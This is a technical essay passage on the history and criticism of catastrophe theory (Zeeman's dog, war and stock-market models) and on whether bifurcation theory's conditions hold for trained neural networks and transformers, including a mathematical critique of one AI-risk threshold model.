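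The intervention in the other direction also worked, but not for the intended reason. Strings with nearly equal counts should have raised λ for the counting rule, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. The average accuracy rose to 0.497. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order estimate. An engineer who relied on the calculation would have got the right result by luck, and might not get it on a different task.

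Measuring susceptibilities in larger models seems feasible. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and finds 510 interpretable clusters, about half of which match features from sparse autoencoders. The clusters remain coherent when the susceptibilities come from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Wang and Murfet also tested whether changing a model's data can steer it, but only on the two small tasks.

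Patterning also assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis, not a theorem. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related objection. A susceptibility is an average over weights sampled near a checkpoint and does not measure what the network does when training continues, so it doesn't show how much the response would vary between continuations. Wang and Murfet's retraining experiments partly answer this, because they trained models on the altered data with several random seeds, and the results moved in the intended direction on both tasks.

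## What went wrong when catastrophe theory was applied to other sciences

The two positions disagree about what the controls are, but both assume that engineers will learn something useful by finding them. Sceptics doubt this, and their best evidence is the history of catastrophe theory. In the 1970s, mathematicians applied Thom's classification of jumps to dog behaviour, wars, stock markets and prisons. Other mathematicians soon attacked much of this work, and during the 1980s economists and many other social scientists abandoned the theory.

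### What Thom and Zeeman hoped for

Thom set out his classification in a 1972 book largely about embryos, where smoothly varying tissue turns into distinct organs. Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at Warwick, named the theory and applied it to other fields. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, compares Zeeman's role to St Paul's.

Zeeman (1976) argues in the *Scientific American* article *Catastrophe Theory* that calculus suits smooth change, but biology and the social sciences are full of sudden change, so catastrophe theory could become a mathematical language for sciences that had none. By then Zeeman had modelled heartbeats, nerve impulses, stock-market crashes, quarrels and self-pity.

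In 1977, the announcement of a lecture by Zeeman quoted a description of catastrophe theory as the most important development in mathematics since calculus. The mathematician Stephen Smale began a review of Zeeman's collected papers with this announcement, according to Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*. In the review, Smale (1978) judged that the theory had limited substance and that its supporters had oversold it.

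The hope had a reasonable basis. Thom's theorem covers every typical potential, so it applies even when nobody knows the potential. A scientist who could name two controls but not write down any equations would still know that a jump had to be a fold, possibly near a cusp. The classification therefore seemed to offer a starting point for fields with no agreed mechanisms.

### The angry, frightened dog

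Zeeman's best-known example begins with Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour and proposed that a dog's face shows its mood fairly reliably. The more it opens its mouth or bares its teeth, the angrier it is, and the flatter its ears, the more frightened it is. An angry dog attacks, a frightened dog flees, and a dog that is both may do either but is unlikely to stand calmly.

Zeeman models a dog's behaviour with two controls, rage and fear. The state is the behaviour itself, on a scale from retreat through cowering, neutrality and growling to attack. Because the dog has two likely behaviours at some combinations of rage and fear, Zeeman concludes that the surface showing its behaviour must have the folded shape of the cusp.

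The model predicts that an attacking dog that gradually becomes more afraid will keep attacking for a while and then suddenly flee, and that a cowering dog that gradually becomes angrier will suddenly attack. It also predicts that, at the same levels of rage and fear, a dog may attack or retreat depending on which emotion came first.

Zeeman's article contains no measurements of dogs. It proposes using Lorenz's facial cues to measure the two controls, rage and fear, and it assumes a scale for behaviour. It also does not connect rage and fear to the two coefficients in the cusp equation, so the model cannot predict how much fear makes an angry dog flee.

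It is easy to supply a formula linking rage and fear to the cusp's parameters in Zeeman's model of dog aggression. With R for rage, F for fear and x for aggression, one choice is μ = R + F − 1.5 and ε = R − F in the cusp equation x′ = μx − x³ + ε. If rage is held at 1 and fear rises from zero, the attacking state vanishes at F = 1.25, where x falls from 0.5 to −1. At F = 1.1 there are two stable states, at 0.67 and −0.85, and the dog's history determines which one it is in. An experimenter could refute this version of the model, but the 1.5 and the equal weights for rage and fear are arbitrary, and nothing Zeeman reports about dogs suggests them.

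In his article, Zeeman described the model as "phenomenological" and conceded that it restates, at a more abstract level, the question of why a dog behaves as it does. He then suggested a mechanism, in which each mood is an attractor of a network in the midbrain, but gave no equations for that network.

Zeeman's war model, developed with Carlos Isnard, has the same structure. Threat and cost replace rage and fear, and the state variable is a nation's policy, which ranges from surrender to full-scale attack. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion splits into doves and hawks, and the government follows whichever opinion gives it the most support. A threatened nation can therefore make repeated concessions and then suddenly declare war.

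### The arguments against these models

In 1977, the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published an attack on the applications in *Nature*, and Gina Kolata reported on the controversy in *Science* under a headline about an emperor with no clothes. Sussmann and Zahler (1978) use the war model as their main example in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*. They argue that such models only restate that discontinuities exist, that their hypotheses are ambiguous or far-fetched, and that they make no real use of deep mathematics. Some of the objections to the models are much stronger than others.

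The most damaging objection concerns the choice of controls. Zeeman put threat and cost into his model of war as substitutes for rage and fear, without having discovered that they control its outbreak. A model of riots at Gartree Prison in 1972 did use data, but each control was a sum of different records. "Alienation" combined punishments and segregation, while "tension" combined sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. A researcher free to combine records this way can try many combinations until the points seem to lie on two sheets. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, defends much of catastrophe theory but accepts most of the criticism of this study.

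The theorem is also local, whereas the models use it globally. Robbin's precise statement for two controls is that, in a neighbourhood of an equilibrium, a typical potential is equivalent to one with no bifurcation, to a fold or to a cusp. The theorem does not determine how far that neighbourhood extends. In the equation for the dog, if rage stays at 1 and fear keeps rising, the attacking state reappears when F passes 6.1. Nobody would expect extreme terror to make attack possible again, and the prediction arises only because the cubic equation is extended too far.

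Zeeman's "catastrophe machine", a toy he invented, also shows that finding two modes at some control values does not determine the shape of the whole surface. It is a cardboard disc that turns on a pivot, with two rubber bands attached near its edge. One band is fixed at its far end, and the operator moves the far end of the other. The positions of this moving end at which the disc suddenly swings round form a closed diamond with four cusps. The disc has two stable positions when the end is inside the diamond and one when it is outside. An observer who tried only a few positions inside would see two modes, as with the dog, but could not tell whether the boundary was a diamond or an open wedge.

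Another objection is that the theorem permits changes of coordinates that strip the variables of their meaning. Two potentials count as equivalent if smooth changes

c′ = γ(c), v′ = φ(c, v)

turn one into the other, apart from a term that depends only on the controls. Here c stands for the controls and v for the state. The new controls can be any smooth, reversible mixture of the old ones, and the new state can depend on the controls as well. So the x in the normal form need not be aggression. It could be aggression adjusted for rage and fear in some unknown way.

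Such changes of coordinates preserve the number of stable states and the sharp point of the cusp, but not the position of the threshold or the size of the jump. An engineer cannot use the theorem alone to find which combination of weights to change. The calculations in the earlier sections provide this information because they start from the network's own equations and keep track of the change of coordinates.

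Thom's theorem also requires a potential, which most systems with several state variables lack. For example, more rabbits lead to more foxes, but more foxes lead to fewer rabbits, so the two populations can rise and fall in a cycle. A state that only moves downhill on a potential cannot cycle. Zeeman acknowledges this difficulty for brains, whose alpha rhythm is a cycle, and says that there was no complete theory of jumps between cycles. The economist Yves Balasko came to agree with the critics because economic models rarely have a potential.

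This objection matters less now than it did in the 1970s, because centre-manifold reduction can produce the fold and the cusp in systems with no potential. However, to carry out the reduction, a scientist has to know the equations or at least be able to measure the behaviour near the threshold.

A related problem is the use of time as a control. The state is supposed to settle while the controls stay fixed or change slowly, but time cannot be held fixed. According to Rosser, Guckenheimer (1973) raised this problem well before the public quarrel. Thom replied that a catastrophe could be part of a larger system that includes time, if the system's path crosses the critical surface cleanly instead of grazing it. Rosser accepts this in principle but thinks it would be very hard to check.

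Finally, the predictions were often too loose to be proved wrong. In Zeeman's article, two modes of behaviour indicate a cusp, and a third indicates a butterfly, which has two more controls. When public opinion about a war includes a party that favours negotiation, Zeeman replaces the cusp with a butterfly instead of treating the cusp model as refuted. Hysteresis is a sign of a cusp, but water normally boils and condenses at the same temperature, so for water he adds the rule that the system always occupies the lowest minimum of its potential. To explain why stock markets crash but seldom shoot up, he says that prices feed back on the controls.

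Some of these adjustments are correct. The rule for water has a sound basis in physics, and under special conditions water can be heated past its boiling point without boiling. But the adjustments in the social examples have no independent support, and together they allow almost any pattern of jumps.

One of Zeeman's predictions could be refuted by watching fish on a reef. A fish that meets a larger intruder away from its nest flees until it is within a certain distance of the nest, then turns to fight. A fish that starts at the nest chases the intruder out to a certain distance, then gives up. The cusp model implies that the fish turns to fight closer to the nest than where it gives up the chase.

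But a much simpler rule, that a fish tends to continue what it is already doing, makes the same prediction. An equally simple rule for the dog is that it flees when fear exceeds rage by some margin, attacks when rage exceeds fear by that margin, and otherwise carries on as before. This rule reproduces both kinds of jump and the dependence on history. The cusp model adds the prediction that the margin shrinks to zero as total arousal falls. In the version above, the margin is 0.385μ^(3/2), so halving μ reduces it by a factor of 2.8. Measuring the margin at several levels of arousal would have tested the cusp model against the simpler rule, but Zeeman reports no such experiment.

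### Replies to the critics

The criticism was not all fair. Sussmann and Zahler argued that a surface of some kind can be fitted to any set of points, so a local estimate can never confirm a global shape. Rosser replies that this would rule out statistical tests of every non-linear model. The critics also complained that important papers on catastrophe theory had first appeared in unrefereed conference proceedings, which Rosser finds petty in retrospect. (Their opponents had already answered in kind with a satire by "Fussbudget and Snarler".)

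Rosser's main example of unjust criticism is the criticism of Zeeman's 1974 model of the stock market. In the model, traders called fundamentalists buy a share when it costs less than they think it is worth, and traders called chartists buy when its price is rising. The model's state is the rate at which prices change. If chartists have little influence, prices adjust smoothly, but if they have a lot, a small fall in demand can start a crash.

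Zahler and Sussmann called Zeeman's stock market model unscientific because its chartists, who trade on price trends, do not have rational expectations. Many economists at the time would have agreed. But in October 1987 the US market fell by 22% in one day, and models with trend-following traders have since become common. Rosser concludes that Zeeman has been vindicated.

That seems right about the traders but less so about the cusp. Economists adopted the model's idea that a market's stability depends on the balance between the two groups of traders, but few of them use catastrophe theory to express it.

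Rosser finds applications in economics that do meet the mathematical conditions, including models of trade between regions. In 1986, Carl Walters used a fold model of predator-prey interaction to study how many trout people could catch in the Great Lakes without causing a collapse. Later economists sometimes used the mathematics without the name. In 2003, for example, Florian Wagener used a cusp to analyse a polluted lake without mentioning catastrophe theory. Rosser concludes that economists were right to discard the exaggerated claims but should have kept the method for the cases that suit it.

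Thom defended the theory differently, conceding in 1983 that the criticism of the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded". He thought the theory's purpose was to classify analogies, so supplying only analogies was not a failing. In a later interview, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), he took the criticism that the theory was metaphor as a compliment and said that a metaphor is progress where there was nothing before. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* likewise accepts that the practical results are limited and defends the theory for its philosophical importance.

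This position is coherent, and a good analogy can suggest an experiment. But it offers little to an engineer, because knowing that a network's sudden change resembles the buckling of a beam does not identify the weights responsible.

### Successes that started from known laws

In a review of the controversy that Johnson and Lacher (1983) edited for the US Office of Naval Research, the mathematician Ian Stewart considers the applications in physics successful and sound. He writes that physicists begin with an established equation and deduce the catastrophe from it, whereas social scientists usually begin with the observed jumps and propose a catastrophe that would produce them.

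Optics shows the difference. A caustic is a bright curve where light rays bunch together, such as the pointed curve that sunlight makes on the surface of a cup of coffee. Robbin derives one from distances alone. Suppose a wave leaves every point of a curve in the plane at the same moment, and let V(a, b, u) be the distance from the point (a, b) to the point on the curve labelled u. A ray from u reaches (a, b) if ∂V/∂u = 0, which means that the ray leaves the curve at a right angle. The caustic consists of the points where ∂²V/∂u² is also zero.

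For the ellipse x²/4 + y²/3 = 1, the caustic has the equations

a = 0.5 cos³t, b = −0.577 sin³t.

The ellipse's caustic has four cusps, two of them 0.5 from the centre along the long axis and two 0.577 from the centre along the short axis. The shape of the ellipse fixes their positions, with no free parameters. The controls are positions in the plane, so no one has to decide how to measure them, and the potential comes from the way light travels. According to Zeeman, the physicist Michael Berry used more complicated catastrophes to predict new results about caustics and then confirmed them by experiment.

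Zeeman's work on the stability of ships uses similar geometry. The water pushes a ship upwards through the centre of its submerged volume, and the ship can rest only when this centre is directly below or above its centre of gravity. As the ship tilts, the centre of the submerged volume traces a curve. The perpendiculars to this curve bunch together along a second curve, just as the rays do, and the second curve has a cusp at the point naval architects call the metacentre. If the crew loads cargo so high that the centre of gravity rises above the metacentre, the upright position becomes unstable. Here the potential is energy, and the control is the position of the centre of gravity, which the crew can calculate before sailing.

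In a recent case, described in the first section, Ribes Metidieri and colleagues found a fold for a small body orbiting a black hole around its equator. Tilted orbits have an additional conserved quantity, the Carter constant, and their potential has a cusp. Physicists had already found that the same equation describes the start of the plunge for both kinds of orbit, although tilted orbits are more complicated.

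The classification explains why. Even when the potential has a cusp, the body leaves its orbit by crossing a fold line. Near a fold, the force is proportional to μ − x². Gravitational waves gradually drain the body's energy, so μ falls at a nearly steady rate, and in suitable units the motion follows

x″ = −t − x².

Physicists had already found this equation, known as Painlevé I, without catastrophe theory. But the theory explains why even a detail as large as the tilt of the orbit doesn't change the equation's form.

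### Observable signs of a catastrophe

Psychologists have no equation for a child's reasoning, so some looked for a way to test for a catastrophe without one. Zeeman had listed five properties of the cusp: two modes, sudden jumps, hysteresis, an inaccessible region between the modes, and divergence, in which nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. The physicist Robert Gilmore later extended the list to eight. In 1992, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed using these signs, called catastrophe flags, to study how children learn that pouring water into a narrower glass does not change how much there is.

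The three added signs can appear before any jump. They follow from the fold equation x′ = μ − x², whose stable state is √μ.

| Sign | Formula | At μ = 0.25 | At μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recover from a small push | 1/(2√μ) | 1 | 5 |
| Shift in the state per unit change in μ | 1/(2√μ) | 1 | 5 |
| Variance under small random shocks of strength σ | σ²/(4√μ) | 0.5σ² | 2.5σ² |

All three grow by the same factor as the threshold approaches. This prediction is much more specific than saying that a jump will occur, and it can turn out to be wrong.

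Some of the signs are stronger evidence than others. If only some pupils in a class have had a lesson, the class's scores can form two modes with a gap between them even if no child ever makes a jump. Measuring the same children repeatedly helps, but a steep, continuous improvement can still look like a jump if the measurements are far apart. Hysteresis is harder to explain away. To test for it, a researcher could gradually make the glass narrower and then wider again, and see whether a child's judgement switches at a different width in each direction. But a child whose judgement does so might just be repeating the previous answer.

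Slow recovery from small disturbances is not conclusive evidence that a system is about to jump. It also occurs near a supercritical pitchfork, where the state does not jump, and it may be absent when a large shock pushes the system from one stable state to another. The case for a bifurcation is strongest when several signs appear together in the same individual and change as the equation predicts.

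### Fitting a cusp to data

The other reform was statistical. From 1978, Loren Cobb developed a method for fitting cusp models to data. Add random shocks of strength σ to the cusp equation and wait for the state to settle into a steady pattern. The probability of finding it near x is then proportional to

exp(−2V(x)/σ²),

where V is the potential. Valleys in the potential become peaks in the distribution. The researcher writes μ and ε as weighted sums of measured variables and finds the weights that make the observed data most probable. This improves on the Gartree study because the data determine the weights, and because the fit can be compared with that of an ordinary regression.

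Rosser describes one of the few economic studies that used this method. In 1986, Fischer and Jammernegg fitted a cusp to US inflation data from 1957 to 1983 and placed the cusp point where unemployment and expected inflation were both about 7%. They inferred that the economy jumped to the upper sheet in 1973–74, fell back, jumped again at the end of 1977, and returned smoothly around the cusp point after 1980. These are many transitions to infer from a single history. Rosser calls the model behind the fit ad hoc.

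Flexibility is a general problem with these fits. With two measured variables, μ and ε need three coefficients each, and placing x on the scale of the data requires two more, making eight. A linear regression on the same variables has four parameters, including the error variance. Doubling the number of parameters should be expected to improve the fit, so a fair comparison has to penalise the extra ones. The psychologist Stephen Guastello similarly argued that GEMCAT, another method for fitting cusps, has so many parameters that it tends to find cusps that are not there. Cobb's method is also limited when applied to change over time, because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present one.

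Even the number of peaks can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose that pupils' ability x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that a pupil of ability x answers a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−x)) of the questions correctly. The distribution of ability has one peak, at the average, but the distribution of scores has two, near 2% and 98%, each nearly twice as high as the middle. A researcher who fitted a cusp to the scores would find two modes, although no pupil has jumped and ability has no second stable state. The smooth changes of coordinates that Thom's theorem permits can therefore create or remove the second peak that Cobb's method is meant to detect.

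### Four questions to ask of a bifurcation model

The naval review recommended funding projects only if they named their variables, argued that the model was plausible, and explained which variables they would measure and how. It also warned against loose hypotheses and against proposals to explain a complex phenomenon with little effort. Together with the failures and successes above, these standards suggest four questions about any model of this kind:

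- Did someone derive the equations, or assume them?
- Is there a way to identify the controls that does not depend on the jump itself?
- Could the prediction fail?
- Does a simpler model do as well?

The caustic easily meets the first three criteria, and no simpler account predicts its shape. The dog model's equation was assumed, the model was never tested, and two thresholds reproduce most of its behaviour. It does include a proposed method for measuring its controls.

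Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows that the questions are still useful. In Perrier's model, a control parameter α varies at random, and an AI system changes abruptly if α passes a threshold. The system's state x might represent its misalignment, or how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The loss is zero below the threshold and a function of x above it. Perrier wants to relate the chance of an extreme loss to the chance of crossing the threshold.

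Perrier takes the potential V = x³ − αx from catastrophe theory without deriving it from any AI system, and presents no data. Perrier suggests that the control parameter α could be computing power, the degree to which a system acts as an agent, or the strength of an attack, but does not settle on one. As it stands, no observation could count against the model.

The chosen equation also conflicts with the paper's assumptions. Perrier assumes that the system has a safe stable state near zero below the threshold and jumps to a distant one above it. But the slope of the potential is 3x² − α, which is never zero when α is negative, so the system has no stable state below the threshold. Above the threshold, it has one at √(α/3), which grows continuously from zero as α increases and is only 0.1 at α = 0.03.

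The result about extreme losses has a similar problem. It requires ever larger losses to occur ever closer to the threshold, but in this fold they occur further away. If the loss is x², one of Perrier's examples, it equals α/3 above the threshold, so a loss of 10 requires α = 30. Large losses are then as rare as large values of α. If α follows a bell curve, extreme losses are very unlikely. Perrier obtains frequent extreme losses only by assuming a suitable distribution for α. A model without a bifurcation, in which the loss rises in proportion to the excess of α over a limit, gives the same answer.

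Changing the sign of α in the potential would give the safe state Perrier wants, which would vanish at the threshold. But a fold does not determine where the system goes next, so the size of the loss would have to come from a model of the AI system itself. Perrier lists mapping normal forms to the behaviour of AI systems as future work.

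## Whether trained networks meet the theory's conditions

Some catastrophe models of the 1970s failed because Thom's theorem did not apply to the systems they described. Trained networks have exact equations, so researchers can check the theory's conditions directly. The standard normal forms require that a single direction becomes critical while the others stay stable, that the system has no special symmetry, that its equations are smooth and free of noise, and that it runs long enough to settle. Networks violate all of these conditions to some extent. How much this matters depends partly on whether the weights are control parameters or state variables.

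### Too many flat directions

When the state variables are the network's weights, Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction reduces the problem to one equation in one unknown only if the Hessian has a single zero eigenvalue. Most networks have more weights than their task needs, and their Hessians have many zero eigenvalues.

*The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* gives the count for a simple case. A network has d inputs, m linear hidden neurons and one output. Its incoming weights form an m × d matrix W, its outgoing weights v stay fixed, and its output is vᵀWx. If W changes by δW, the output changes by vᵀδWx, so the second-order change in the squared-error loss is

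½(vᵀδW) Σ (vᵀδW)ᵀ,

where Σ is the matrix of average products of the inputs. The Hessian with respect to W is therefore

(vvᵀ) ⊗ Σ,

which means that its block for hidden neurons i and j is v_i v_j Σ. The curvature is zero whenever vᵀδW = 0. That is d equations in md unknowns, so the Hessian has rank d and (m − 1)d null directions. For m = 100 and d = 10, 990 of the 1,000 directions are flat. (Alexander also verified this count in the proof checker Lean.) With two hidden neurons and v = (1, 1), for instance, raising one neuron's incoming weights and lowering the other's by the same amounts leaves the output exactly as it was.

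Adding layers does not remove the flatness. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) count the eigenvalues for deep linear networks with idealised data and starting weights. For three 10 × 10 weight matrices and a target of rank 2, their formula gives 36 non-zero eigenvalues out of 300. They call the gap between the larger and smaller non-zero eigenvalues a "bifurcation", but it is a split in the spectrum, not a change in long-run behaviour.

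Every entry in Thom's table has zero curvature in at least one direction, so zero curvature alone does not put a point outside his classification. A point like xⁿ needs only n − 2 controls, because the xⁿ term limits how a small perturbation can break it up. A continuous family of equivalent minima has no such term along the direction in which they lie. For example, the minima of the potential V(x, y) = x² fill the y-axis. Adding a small function g(y) gives the valley floor the shape of g, which can have any number of minima in any positions. No finite number of controls covers every case. Thom's theorem leaves such valleys out because a typical potential has none, but networks have them because of the way their weights combine.

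The usual fix is weight decay. A penalty of ½α times the sum of the squared weights adds α to every eigenvalue, so the valley floor slopes towards the smallest weights and has a single minimum. However, all (m − 1)d formerly flat directions then have the same curvature, α. If a control lowered these curvatures equally, they would all reach zero at once. Alexander relies on the non-linearity of the hidden neurons to lower them by different amounts, so that one reaches zero first.

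In the 50-weight example described earlier, the smallest curvature reaches zero at λ = 0.721, by which point the second-smallest has fallen from 0.004 to 0.0006. If the second-smallest kept falling at its average rate, it would reach zero at about λ = 0.85, so the description with a single unknown holds only over a fairly narrow range of λ. Alexander instead cites the ratio of the smallest curvature to the second-smallest, which is 0.009. Because the smallest curvature is zero at the exact crossing, this ratio mostly reflects how close the nearest sampled λ was to the crossing.

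The repair also changes how the bifurcation should be interpreted. In Alexander's first-order formula, the threshold is proportional to the penalty α. Moving along the original flat directions did not change the linear network's output, so a bifurcation along one of them may rearrange the weights without changing behaviour much.

Alexander's wider networks had no crossing because each hidden neuron's incoming weights shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m. The neuron's input then stays in the range where tanh is nearly linear, so the curvature stays close to α. Alexander gives two incompatible rates at which the threshold rises with width, 0.01 and 0.057 per neuron, and only 0.057 fits the width at which the crossings stop.

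Flat directions are much less of a problem if the weights are the control parameters. The eigenvalues that matter are then those of the activation dynamics. A weight change that doesn't affect those dynamics just moves the network along the bifurcation surface, so the 990 flat directions do no harm. The theory requires that only one pattern of activity becomes critical, and a recurrent network can meet that condition however redundant its weights are.

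### Identical neurons and rescaled weights

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, does not change a network's output. In most trained networks the neurons differ, so swapping them gives a separate copy of the same solution elsewhere in weight space. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! such copies, but their existence does not flatten the Hessian at any of them. The symmetry matters locally where neurons are identical. This is the case when all the weights are zero, and training from small weights starts close to that state.

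Alexander argues that when neurons are identical, the Hessian is already degenerate while the network is linear, which prevents a bifurcation at any later λ. The proof is hard to follow because it shows that shifting identical neurons in opposite directions leaves the output unchanged, but then assigns the same shift a positive curvature before concluding that a flat direction exists.

With one input and v = (1, 1), the Hessian is proportional to [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has a zero eigenvalue in the direction (1, −1). Symmetry is not the reason for this flat direction, because by the count above the network would have just as many flat directions if its outgoing weights differed. Identical neurons also don't rule out a later bifurcation, because weight decay raises this eigenvalue to α as well. Alexander found degeneracy from the start in an experiment without weight decay.

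The symmetry makes several eigenvalues reach zero together. Ten identical neurons can become different from one another in nine independent directions, and exchanging neurons turns these directions into one another, so all nine have the same curvature. One control parameter is therefore enough to bring all nine eigenvalues to zero, which would require 45 separate conditions without the symmetry.

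Equivariant bifurcation theory, which takes symmetry into account from the start, can handle this case. Let a_j be the amount by which neuron j departs from the average along the critical pattern. The departures sum to zero, and the simplest potential that permutations leave unchanged is

V = −½μ Σa_j² + ⅓q Σa_j³ + higher terms.

With two neurons, a₂ = −a₁, so the cubic terms cancel and the bifurcation is usually a pitchfork. With three, one neuron differs from the other two along the line a = (2s, −s, −s), where V = −3μs² + 2qs³. This is the potential of a transcritical bifurcation, so the neurons can jump to an arrangement of unequal groups unless a further symmetry sets q to zero. The number of identical neurons therefore affects which normal form applies, and assuming a fold would give the wrong equation.

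A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling is a continuous symmetry, so each hidden neuron ordinarily adds one flat direction to the loss. The two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − s)² has the same symmetry, and every point on the curve w₁w₂ = s is a minimum. A convention such as w₁ = w₂ removes the redundancy. If s is positive and α is smaller than s, adding weight decay of strength α makes w₁ = w₂ at the minima and gives the flat direction a curvature of 2α.

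In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet treats such symmetries as relatively uninteresting because they are present nearly everywhere. Other degeneracies vary from one region of weight space to another, and no convention removes them. If s = 0 in the two-weight network, the minima fill both axes. At most of these minima one direction is flat. At the origin both are, but the weights can move along only one axis at a time and stay at a minimum. Singular learning theory can measure this kind of degeneracy but does not turn it into a normal form with a single critical direction.

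### Kinks, finite steps and noise

Alexander's reduction assumes an activation function with four continuous derivatives. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so even the first derivative is discontinuous. In a recurrent ReLU network, the dynamics are exactly linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. The quadratic coefficient of the fold is then zero, so an ordinary fold cannot occur. Fixed points disappear at the boundaries instead, as in this example:

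next x = μ + 0.5x if x is negative, and μ + 2x otherwise.

At μ = −0.1, there is a stable fixed point at −0.2 and an unstable one at 0.1. As μ rises to zero, both move to the boundary, and then they vanish in the border collision described earlier. The stable point's multiplier stays at 0.5 until the point vanishes, whereas in a smooth fold it would rise to 1. Recovery from small pushes therefore does not slow down, and the amplified channel that Hazelden and Shea-Brown describe does not form.

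A critical direction may still exist. The threshold is where one coordinate of the fixed point reaches zero, so the engineer can differentiate that coordinate with respect to the weights. The theory of piecewise-smooth systems therefore offers a replacement, although its standard cases are different. Eisenmann and colleagues list, for example, a degenerate flip, in which infinitely many two-step cycles exist at the threshold.

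Some recent language models avoid kinks by using smooth activations. The feedback map has derivatives of every order for the dense models in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. In mixture-of-experts models, a small change in the state can send an input to different experts, and the output may jump, which is a worse problem for the theory than a kink.

Training is usually idealised as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously down the loss gradient. Real training takes finite steps, which can add bifurcations that the loss surface does not have. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, illustrates this with the loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has minima at u = 1 and u = −1. Gradient flow converges to one of these minima. Gradient descent no longer converges once the learning rate η exceeds 1. It then goes through a series of period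 doublings, and near η = 1.6 it jumps between the valleys around the two minima.

Even the condition that only one direction becomes critical at a time can fail here. In a small transformer that trained on all its data at every step, Farid found several Hessian eigenvalues 5% to 14% above the stability limit 2/η, although the curvature along the actual step equalled 2/η. The corresponding multipliers were between about −1.1 and −1.3, so more than one direction had passed the flip threshold. A one-variable flip normal form describes that state poorly. Farid discusses one repair, the "central flow" of Cohen and colleagues, which is a differential equation for the average path of the weights. It does not track each oscillation, but it predicts the loss curves of real networks.

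Finite steps also disturb symmetries. In the two-weight network, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, but a gradient step multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e = w₁w₂ − s is the remaining error. A step with η = 0.1 and e = 1 shrinks this difference by 1%. The weights therefore drift between settings that compute the same function, even though those settings have the same loss.

Training is noisy because each step uses a small random batch of data. Near the fold x′ = μ − x², the barrier between the stable state and escape has height 4μ^(3/2)/3. If random shocks have strength D, the average time to escape grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by D. At D = 0.01, the barrier falls to the size of the noise when μ is 0.038, so the state may well escape before μ reaches zero, and at a different time in each run. The underlying equation still has a bifurcation, but an engineer can predict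 only a range of thresholds, which narrows as batches get larger.

### What evolves in a transformer

A transformer that processes a text in a single pass applies a fixed number of layers and then stops, so it has no fixed point that a bifurcation could remove. To apply bifurcation theory, researchers must first choose a process that repeats.

| Process | State | Time | Controls | Long-run behaviour |
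|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through layers | Activations at every position | Layer number | Weights and input | None, because the pass ends |
| Looping one block | Activations at every position | Number of repetitions | Weights and input | A fixed point or continued motion |
| Generating text | The text so far | Number of tokens | Temperature, added vectors and weights | Repetition or varied text |
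| Training | Weights | Training step | Data, learning rate and weight penalty | Where the weights settle, if they do |

Each layer adds an update to the activations it receives, so it is natural to treat layers as time. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) shows that, under certain continuity assumptions, the activations approach the solution of a differential equation as the number of layers grows. But a trained model has between 6 and about 100 layers, by Farid's count, and each has its own weights, so the rule for updating the activations changes at every layer.

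The small number of layers would be a problem even if they all shared the same weights. Suppose a fold has just removed a fixed point, and each layer adds μ − x² to the state x, with μ = −0.001. Drifting through the slow region takes about π/√0.001, or 99, layers. A 24-layer network ends long before that, so losing the fixed point would barely change its output. The state can cross the slow region within 24 layers only if μ is below about −0.017. A finite stack of smooth layers is also a smooth function of its weights, so its activations can change steeply as the weights change but cannot jump.

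A limited version of the theory can still apply despite this. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, define a basin as a set of states from which the remaining layers produce the same output, but stress that these are not attractor basins in the usual sense. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) describes something closer to a bifurcation controlled by the weights. In a simplified 24-layer model, activations shrink from layer to layer if a certain combination of weight matrices is negative definite and grow if it is positive definite. However, the model omits the feed-forward parts and normalisation, and normalisation usually keeps activations from growing without limit.

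Looped transformers fit the theory much better because they apply one block repeatedly with the same weights. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained small ones to decide whether a number was positive or negative and to retain the decision after the number was gone. Normalisation made isolated fixed points unlikely, so Kim restored them with a decay term that pulls the state towards zero, much as weight decay restores an isolated minimum in training. With this term, an equal shift in every activation decays at a known rate whatever the network has learned, so Kim removed that pattern before looking for the critical multiplier.

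Kim raised the evidence for one decision and tracked the fixed point of the other in ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In five networks, the fixed point disappeared in a fold bifurcation. In one, it remained but became unstable in a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, and in another it stayed stable throughout the tested range. The other three networks never had two stable decisions. All ten were perfectly accurate on the task, so an engineer can't determine which normal form to use from a network's architecture or accuracy.

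Where there was a fold, the theory was accurate. It predicts that the passage time just past the fold, multiplied by one minus the leading multiplier at an equal distance before it, should approach π. Across seven networks, Kim measured an average of 3.146. Kim varied the input rather than the weights, but the same calculation could give a critical direction in weight space. Kim multiplies the critical left eigenvector by the derivative of the map with respect to the input, and the only change would be to use the derivative with respect to the weights.

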